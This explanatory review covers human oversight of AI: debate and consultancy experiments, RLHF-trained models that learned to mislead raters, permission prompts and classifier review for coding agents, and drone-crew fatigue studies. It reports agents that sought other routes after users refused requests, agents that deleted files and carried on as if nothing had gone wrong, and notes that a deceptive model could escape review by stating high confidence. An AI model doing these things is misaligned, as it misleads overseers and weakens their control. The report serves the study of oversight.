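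Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 took over as debater and consultant. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where human judges of debates about hidden stories reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. Stronger consultants, however, made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *Confirmation bias*.

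Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the common practice of training a model by rewarding answers that people approve. After this training, people with three to ten minutes per question approved more of the model's wrong answers than before, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The model had become more convincing without getting better at the tasks. This partly supports the later warning by Mitchell and colleagues that approvals from tired users could teach agents to avoid scrutiny, although Wen's judges were short of time and not necessarily tired.

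### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI adviser was usually right and the judges knew it. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the adviser got three of the four right. Participants answered each question, questioned the adviser, then answered again, spending about seven minutes per question.

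The judges' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by just copying the model's answers.

Participants did worse than chance at catching the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) gave the right answer, whereas guessing would have got about half right. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so the participants were agreeing with it. In 40, or about a fifth of all 192 cases, participants exposed the error themselves by getting the model to contradict itself or by working out the answer from information they had drawn out of it.

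On average, people moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The shift would have taken an undecided person to 82% confidence in the answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Reading both sides is a well-known remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. These participants moved less towards the model's answer than the others did. They scored 73% overall and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right.

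Presenting arguments for both sides is one of the few remedies here with some evidence that it helps judges catch wrong answers. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy less well when they saw the arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with AI judges, which did better with opposing arguments when the model they oversaw was wrong but worse when it was right.

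### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The first study was limited because participants had little time and could not look anything up. In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

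Neither group scored higher than the model. Those with the checklist scored 73% and those without it 74%. Legal, medical and Lojban experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would be useful to a non-expert, so the checklist may have wasted as much time as it saved.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73%. Two of them got nearly 90%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answer. The group is far too small to show that seeing the answer lowered people's scores, but it suggests that a good researcher can score well without it.

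Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's reasoning. A wrong legal answer might cite a real statute, describe it accurately and define its terms properly, but apply it to the wrong party. Someone who runs out of time after checking the first three points will have found only support for the answer.

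The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but online sources may tend to mislead anybody on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require having a large group research the same questions without an AI answer and checking whether their answers shifted in the same direction.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

Bowman's participants beat their model, but Recchia's did not. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues went back to Bowman's data and counted the messages that participants had sent to the assistant. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was wider, at 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the assistant explained the participants' success, one might expect longer conversations to go with right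 answers, but they went with wrong ones.

Recchia's team suggests that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise took the assistant's word for it. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and would score 55% alone by guessing the rest. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. This is well above what either would score alone, even though the person has not detected a single error by examining the model's reasoning.

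This strategy stops working when the model can answer every question the person can. If the 40% of questions the person can answer are all among the 60% the model can answer, the pair scores 60%, the same as the model alone. A protocol that depends on people answering questions the model can't will therefore lose its value as models improve.

The message counts fit the theory of selective deference on exam questions but don't prove it. People probably talk for longer about hard questions, and they get more of those wrong whatever they do. On the questions about stories, the length of the conversation made no difference.

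### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) examines how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already hold firm views. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o served as either two debaters or a single consultant, and could cite reference sources.

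Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy, however, made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so accuracy after debate exceeded accuracy after consultancy by more for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points).

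The consultancy average also combines two large, opposite effects. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Half of the judges who had the right answer gave it up after the consultant argued against it. Even a firm belief did little to protect judges from a fluent adviser with citations, at least when nobody contradicted the adviser.

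Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made the same comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and roughly half in each group started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, a participant might believe that no supersonic airliner had ever flown, and then judge a claim about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

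Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the debate group started below 50% on a two-way question, and people who changed their answers at random would have moved the score towards 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with 80 or 90 people in each. A larger sample, which included others who had read the debates before discussing them, reached 61% after reading. This is better evidence that debate helped, though almost four in ten judgements were still wrong.

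The researchers also combined judges' votes after the debate, giving confident judges more weight, and these groups reached 65% accuracy. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the judges talked and 62.2% after. An organisation that can afford several judges might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them discuss the case.

AI judges gained less consistently from debate. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. This matters for plans to replace the human judge. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses debate mainly to produce reward labels for training, rather than to help a person decide.

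### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind studied a form of help closer to everyday rating work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether single sentences from Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, and individual human raters got 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it got only 60.5% right, while the majority vote of the human raters got 71.3%.

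The researchers then split raters from the same pool into groups, gave them those harder sentences, and showed each group different parts of the fact-checker's work. Some saw only its search results and selected quotations. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence, and one group saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate.

Only the search results and quotations together improved accuracy overall. The full reasoning and verdict helped raters a great deal when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Debate made no difference in either case. The debate version had twice as much text as any other, so raters may have ignored it.

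For several of these experiments, we can work out how often judges were right when the AI was right and how often they were right when it was wrong (the catch rate).

| Task and help | Judges right when the AI was right | Judges right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban, after questioning the model | 82% | 38% |
| COVID-19 claims, before consultancy | 62% | 61% |
| COVID-19 claims, after consultancy | 84% | 37% |
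| Fact-checking, no help | 71% | 62% |
| Fact-checking, search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Fact-checking, reasoning and verdict as well | 86% | Significantly below 62% |

Most of the help in the table raised agreement with the AI. Even the quotations, the best of these aids, did most of their good by leading raters to accept more correct verdicts. The catch rate rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Still, an aid that increases justified trust without lowering the catch rate is worth having, and none of the others managed it. (Debate between two advisers has no row because the judge has no single AI answer to accept or reject.)

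In a later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Raters from the same pool had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. An organisation that tests an aid on new staff should test it again after a few months.

### Rested judges with little at stake

These experiments hardly test the effects of fatigue. Carro's participants judged one case each, and the main part of Recchia's first study took half an hour. Jain's raters worked for one to three hours, long enough for a decline to appear, but the analysis used only each person's first 28 or 42 ratings, to control for differences in speed. In the first round, people made 42 ratings each on average, and nearly half of all the ratings went unused. Those later ratings would have been the most useful for studying fatigue.

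Errors were also common, with the AI wrong in a quarter to a half of the cases that judges saw, and most judges knew that it might well be wrong. A rater at work may see one wrong answer in 50, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that the rater would catch a smaller share of the errors.

Time constrains debate more than it does most remedies. Sessions in Michael's experiment averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. A developer who gives 300 approvals a day would need 20 hours to read a debate before each one. Debate makes sense for a few disputed decisions, such as whether to release a model, and perhaps for a small sample of training data. Paid raters with a quota could not use it on everything either, and they would have good reason to stop after the first round.

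The judges in these studies had opinions about COVID-19 or supersonic flight, but they had nothing to lose from an unwelcome answer. Recchia and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which an evaluator has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human values. The evaluator already knows the model's view, which has influenced them before any protocol begins. Recchia's team calls this an implicit consultancy effect. The evaluator probably also knows which answer their employer would prefer.

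A complicit overseer is worse still, because every protocol here works by giving the judge better information. A product manager whose bonus depends on the release date may understand both sides of a debate and still rule for the side that allows the release. If the debaters are in training, they will learn from the ruling what this judge rewards, so training will amplify the judge's motive in the way Irving and Askell describe for bias. Debate does at least leave a transcript containing the objection, so an auditor could later show that the manager had read it.

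### Should a protocol have to beat simple trust?

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare protocols with open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a protocol had outperformed open consultancy. The experiments by Rahman's and Carro's teams do not provide such a test, since their consultants argued for assigned sides. If judges' decisions are less accurate than the model's own answers, an organisation is paying for oversight that makes its answers worse.

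Michael and colleagues had a good reason for using the other baseline, however. They chose a consultant who is wrong half the time as a worst case, to represent a model that training has taught to sound truthful. A model's average accuracy gives little reassurance if its errors are deliberate and concentrated where they do the most harm. If a model misleads people about one question in 1,000, someone who trusts it completely will be more accurate than almost any human judge, but will catch none of its deceptions.

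The two baselines serve different needs, so an evaluation should report both the catch rate and the share of right answers rejected, then weight them by how much harm each kind of error does in the job at hand. If both errors do equal harm, a judge improves on a model that is right 95% of the time only when the catch rate is more than 19 times the rejection rate. If accepting a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the catch rate needs to be only more than 0.95 times the rejection rate. Fact-checkers for a trivia app should therefore use a different threshold from reviewers of drug doses.

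Jain and colleagues did get better results than simply trusting the AI, by having people judge only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. When raters had the quotations to help them and decided by majority vote, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again, and some from choosing the confidence cut-off on the same sentences used to measure the result.

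This arrangement works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The published figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences it was confident about. The combined system used no human ratings for those sentences, so even perfect raters would have caught fewer than half of the errors. An AI system trying to deceive its overseers could avoid human review just by expressing high confidence. Having people also check a random sample of the confident answers would catch few of these errors, but it would let the organisation estimate how many there are.

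## Tests and usage records of people approving AI agents' actions

The judges in the debate experiments had a transcript to read and several minutes for each answer, but a developer supervising a coding agent gets a few lines of text and may face another request within seconds.

### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a typical example of an approval request. Before running a project's tests, the agent pauses and shows a box with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer no or choose one of three answers that let the command run: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands like this; or yes, and switch to automatic review.

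In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands, but it can read files and run many harmless commands without asking. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same project, which a hurried developer may not realise. If the developer refuses a request and adds a comment, the agent carries on and may look for another way to do the job.

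The approval prompt shows the command an agent will run, but this may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but its effects depend on the script's contents, which the prompt does not show.

### The planted command

In the experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

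Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116), so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

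### Most of the failure came before the fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop of more than two thirds. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Even early in a session, though, testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had refused at the early rate, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 wrong approvals would still have happened.

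This is a problem for models that start from a perfect fresh reviewer. Turan's reviewer catches everything at first and never falls below 20%, so these testers began below the level at which Turan's exhausted reviewer ends. Take the earlier example of an agent that proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who catches 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that would stop 1.1 of the ten on average. If a good guard reduced the queue to 45 requests, nine of them dangerous, the reviewer would stop 1.5. Shortening the queue helps, but most of the dangerous actions still get through. (Even the early rate is below the 25% at which asking a person began to pay in the off-switch example, though that threshold came from invented payoffs.)

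Something other than tiredness during the session must explain most of the misses. The testers may have clicked "yes" out of habit from other software, or stopped reading because they expected nothing dangerous. Some may have read the command without understanding it, or understood it and not cared. Asking them afterwards what the command would have done would have helped distinguish these explanations.

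The fall from 17% to 5% is also an imperfect measure of the vigilance decrement, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would probably have done badly at the tenth prompt too.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in an article explaining why automatic review would become the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous, both of which should have made it easier to catch. The experiment did not test commands that are harmful only because the user never asked for them. The article also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands.

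Two smaller experiments produced much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The table includes only the participants who decided on every action through an ordinary approval prompt.

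| Experiment | Participants | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

People can therefore do much better than 13.6%, at least when bad requests are common and the session is short. Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions instead of commands. Developers have none of these advantages at work, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to what happens there. Yan's figure also depends on what counts as bad. The study counted it as overreach when the assistant called the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, but 30 of the 34 participants allowed the call, perhaps because they were glad of the help.

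### What users do in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no to the agent. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates does not show how many bad commands users approve.

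The 97% also leaves out everyone who has stopped the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of the users of the command-line version had written rules to allow shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

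Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

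### Decay or a change of method?

These records could mean that oversight weakens as people get used to the agent, because they stop checking what it does and interrupting one turn in 11 does little to make up for that. Anthropic instead interprets them as a shift in strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research by more than 100 contributors, also concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. It relies on Anthropic's data for this, so it is not independent evidence for Anthropic's interpretation.

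The reasons for interrupting weaken Anthropic's reading somewhat. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. Most of those corrections probably concern the quality of the work, not its safety.

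Better evidence supports the idea that people watch less closely as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical when there are many steps. The agent stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly makes up for the reduced human involvement, but it may not stop at the right moments.

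Researchers would need catch rates to tell whether users' oversight decays with experience or changes method. They could plant harmful-looking actions in the sessions of people who approve each step and of people who let the agent run, then count how many each group stopped before the actions would have taken effect. They would also need to follow the same users over time, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users would only have to beat the catch rate for individual prompts, which was very low in Anthropic's experiment, for the change of method to count as an improvement.

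The closest available data on outcomes come from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This favours automatic review, but users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged automatic sessions at three times the rate of manual ones, serious harm would be slightly more common per session under automatic review.

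### What developers say, and what goes wrong

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said.

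Three quarters of the survey respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. In an experiment, however, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Although the two groups were different people, the contrast is a reason to distrust what overseers report about their own vigilance. Salerno's team suspects that even the admissions of declining care are underestimates.

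The interviews also reveal reasons for approval that logs would not show. One developer with three hours to deliver some work said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Such time pressure produces the same string of approvals as fatigue or trust. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because it could turn a habit formed under pressure into a standing permission. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the developer could not tell whether it respected the refusals.

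Zhong's team studied 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). A more attentive user would have made no difference when the agent did not ask for approval, and might not have made much difference when the prompt lacked information.

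Like other case reports, these cannot show how often reviewers fail, but they show how serious the harm can be when review fails. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. The agent was also a poor source of warnings, because in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### Asking less often

If people click through prompts because there are too many, sending fewer should help. Yan tested one way to do this. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

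The participants with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, while people who saw every action approved only 40% of the same ones. The participants with rules still felt about as much in control as everyone else.

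Fewer prompts might still help over a long day. Participants spent only about two minutes on rules and prompts, so they had little fatigue to relieve. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that people will examine prompts more closely when they see fewer of them.

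### Reviewing plans

Instead of approving each command, a developer can approve the agent's plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction sets off about ten actions by the agent. Reviewing plans therefore lets people make the kind of decision they are used to making, and requires fewer approvals.

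The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad ones people approved. An experiment that planted a harmful step in some plans would give a catch rate to compare with the 13.6%. Even a perfect review of the plan wouldn't check what the agent does when carrying it out. Zhong's reports include agents that deleted files users had asked them to archive or rename. Checking at intermediate points could catch some of these departures, and Salerno's paper cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred intermediate checks to a single confirmation at the end.

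### Stating the consequences

Some requests look harmless because the evidence against them appeared several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the detailed invoices.

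The researchers gave different groups of 20 people different amounts of help with such requests. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with a fourth version, which organised the same information around the consequence, stating in effect that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and would now send it to the auditor.

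It is fairly clear that showing more information helped, but less clear that summarising the consequence helped further. After adjustment, the summary reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the summary.

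Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, a developer with 300 requests a day would spend almost three hours on them. A reviewer who relies on the summary could also easily miss violations that the software writing it fails to detect. In a separate test, the monitoring system detected 89% of violations.

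Zhong and colleagues spare users much of this reading by letting the agent work on a provisional copy. Their system, YoloFS, holds back every change to the user's files until the user accepts it, shows the agent what each command did, and lets the agent undo its mistakes. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's final review. The researchers did not test whether real users would catch them, and a tired person could accept a long list of changes as easily as a command. Undoing changes cannot help once an agent has read a password or sent a message, so the system prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

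### Automated review, with people for high stakes

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing people's routine approvals with automatic review. It made automatic review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever was flagged.

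An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, is not permission to erase its history.

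When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer route, so the user usually doesn't get a prompt. Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted in only about 7% of conversations in this mode. With fewer interruptions, each one is more likely to deserve attention. But letting the user overrule the classifier is risky. Suppose that ten of 3,000 commands are dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about nine dangerous commands and 12 harmless ones. If a person then had to rule on all 21 and refused 60% of the dangerous ones, as Yan's participants did, only about five of the ten would stay blocked.

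Claude Code hands control back to the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The sessions with the most blocks therefore end up with a person clicking through prompts. For a few actions, such as sending secret data outside the organisation, Anthropic has made approval harder by requiring the user to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This extra effort is useful because nobody can do it by reflex.

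Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and describes the classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". This advice makes sense only if the review is careful. If the most dangerous actions went only to the kind of prompt that 86% of testers approved, they would lose the better of the two checks. An organisation would do better to keep the classifier running on those actions too, and to show the reviewer the likely effects, provide a way to undo them and allow enough time to decide.

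Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that automatic review is better than asking people to approve everything. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he worries more about outsiders who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. A firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against three Claude models under automatic review, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation before relying on that result. Until then, he would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, which greatly limits the harm from a wrong approval by either a classifier or a tired developer.

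## Surveys and clinical studies of drone crews and content moderators

The testers who approved Anthropic's planted command supervised an agent for a single session. Drone crews and content moderators watch screens for harm as a full-time job, some of them for years. Their experience can show how sustained monitoring affects people, although neither job is quite the same as overseeing an AI system, because drone crews fly the aircraft themselves and moderators mostly judge other people's posts. Researchers have usually asked these workers how they feel and have seldom measured how much harm they fail to notice.

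### Drone crews

US Air Force Predator and Reaper drones fly over battlefields abroad while their crews sit in control stations in the United States. A pilot works with a sensor operator, who runs the cameras. The crews follow people and vehicles, watch over troops on the ground, fire missiles and survey the damage. A Predator can stay over a target for up to 24 hours, so crews work in shifts around the clock.

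In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) estimated that full-time drone operators are exposed to wartime imagery for 30 to 50 hours a week. About two thirds of the 1,084 crew members they surveyed worked eight-hour shifts, and 16% worked 12-hour shifts. More than a third changed shifts every 30 days.

Crews complain more about these schedules than about what they see. For *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (2011), Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas surveyed 426 pilots and sensor operators. Among those on active duty, 26% reported high emotional exhaustion, meaning they felt drained or burned out at least one day a week on average, and 16% reported high cynicism about their work. The rates in the National Guard and Reserve were about half as high. In both groups, just over half attributed a moderate or large amount of their stress to shift work, and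 most of the stress they reported came from working conditions rather than from watching combat.

Cynicism is a more worrying result for oversight than exhaustion, because exhausted operators may still want to do the job well. The study describes cynicism as a loss of enthusiasm and a growing complacency, which is close to no longer wanting to do the job well. Yet the two groups did not differ in how effective they felt at work, and both viewed their contributions positively.

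Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, repeated a 2010 survey of drone crews two years later. The share with high distress had fallen from about 20% to 11%, even though the share working evening or night shifts had risen from 43% to 82%. Between the surveys, the Air Force had placed psychologists with high-level security clearances in active-duty drone units. This may explain the fall, but so may differences between the surveys. The first was on paper and the second was online, and the second group had spent less time in the job (58% had served two years or less at their station, compared with 36% in 2010). The main complaints in 2012 were too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours.

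### How many have symptoms of trauma

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which disturbing memories, avoidance and constant alertness persist after a traumatic event. In the survey of 1,084 crew members, 47 (4.3%) reported a pattern of symptoms that fitted the diagnosis. That rate is well below the 10–18% that the researchers cite for troops returning from deployment, but above the rate of less than 1% in drone operators' medical records.

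Operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to show the pattern of PTSD symptoms as those who worked less, and those with more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely as newer arrivals. When the researchers adjusted for the other factors they measured, such as age, rank and shift schedule, both ratios fell below 1.8 and could have been due to chance. The frequency of shift changes, which crews often blame for their stress, did not significantly predict PTSD symptoms either.

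About half of all operators did not answer the survey. If none of the non-respondents had the symptoms, the rate among all operators would be 2.1%, and if 10% of them did, it would be about 7%. The response rate was lowest, at 27%, in the special operations command, whose crews report more exhaustion and cynicism than others. They made up about 23% of all operators but only 13% of those who answered, so the survey probably missed some of the people under the most strain.

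Those who did answer had reasons to play down their symptoms. A psychological diagnosis can end a flying career, and although the survey was anonymous, the invitation came from commanders. But people with symptoms may have been more eager to take part because they wanted someone to know. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. They also did not ask which events people had experienced, and a quarter of the participants had earlier served in combat in other roles, so some of the symptoms may have been unrelated to drone work.

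### Twelve hours at the controls

Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, studied a Reaper squadron that had lengthened its shifts from eight to 12 hours because it had too few people for its missions. Crews worked five shifts in a row, then had two days off. Of the squadron's 145 crew members, 72 took part.

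Before a mission, 30% of pilots and 16% of sensor operators said they were sleepy. Afterwards, 48% of pilots and 38% of sensor operators did. Some said they worried about falling asleep while driving home. Participants also rated their performance at different points in a shift on a scale from −3 (their worst) to 3 (their best), with 0 as their own average.

| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
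|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM shift | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| PM shift | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

Crews felt at their best about three hours in, but participants in Mackworth's clock test were already less accurate after half an hour. Flying a drone may be varied enough to delay the decline, or people may not notice the early part of it. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because it did not count errors or compare the crews' self-ratings with anything they had done. When interviewers asked whether fatigue was affecting their work, 62% of those who answered said yes and 36% said no, though some of those who said no were relying on a lot of caffeine.

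### Moral injury

Drone crews can also suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe was wrong, or from betrayal by those in charge. A sensor operator who sees a civilian die in a strike may be unable to stop thinking about it, even though the operator was never in danger.

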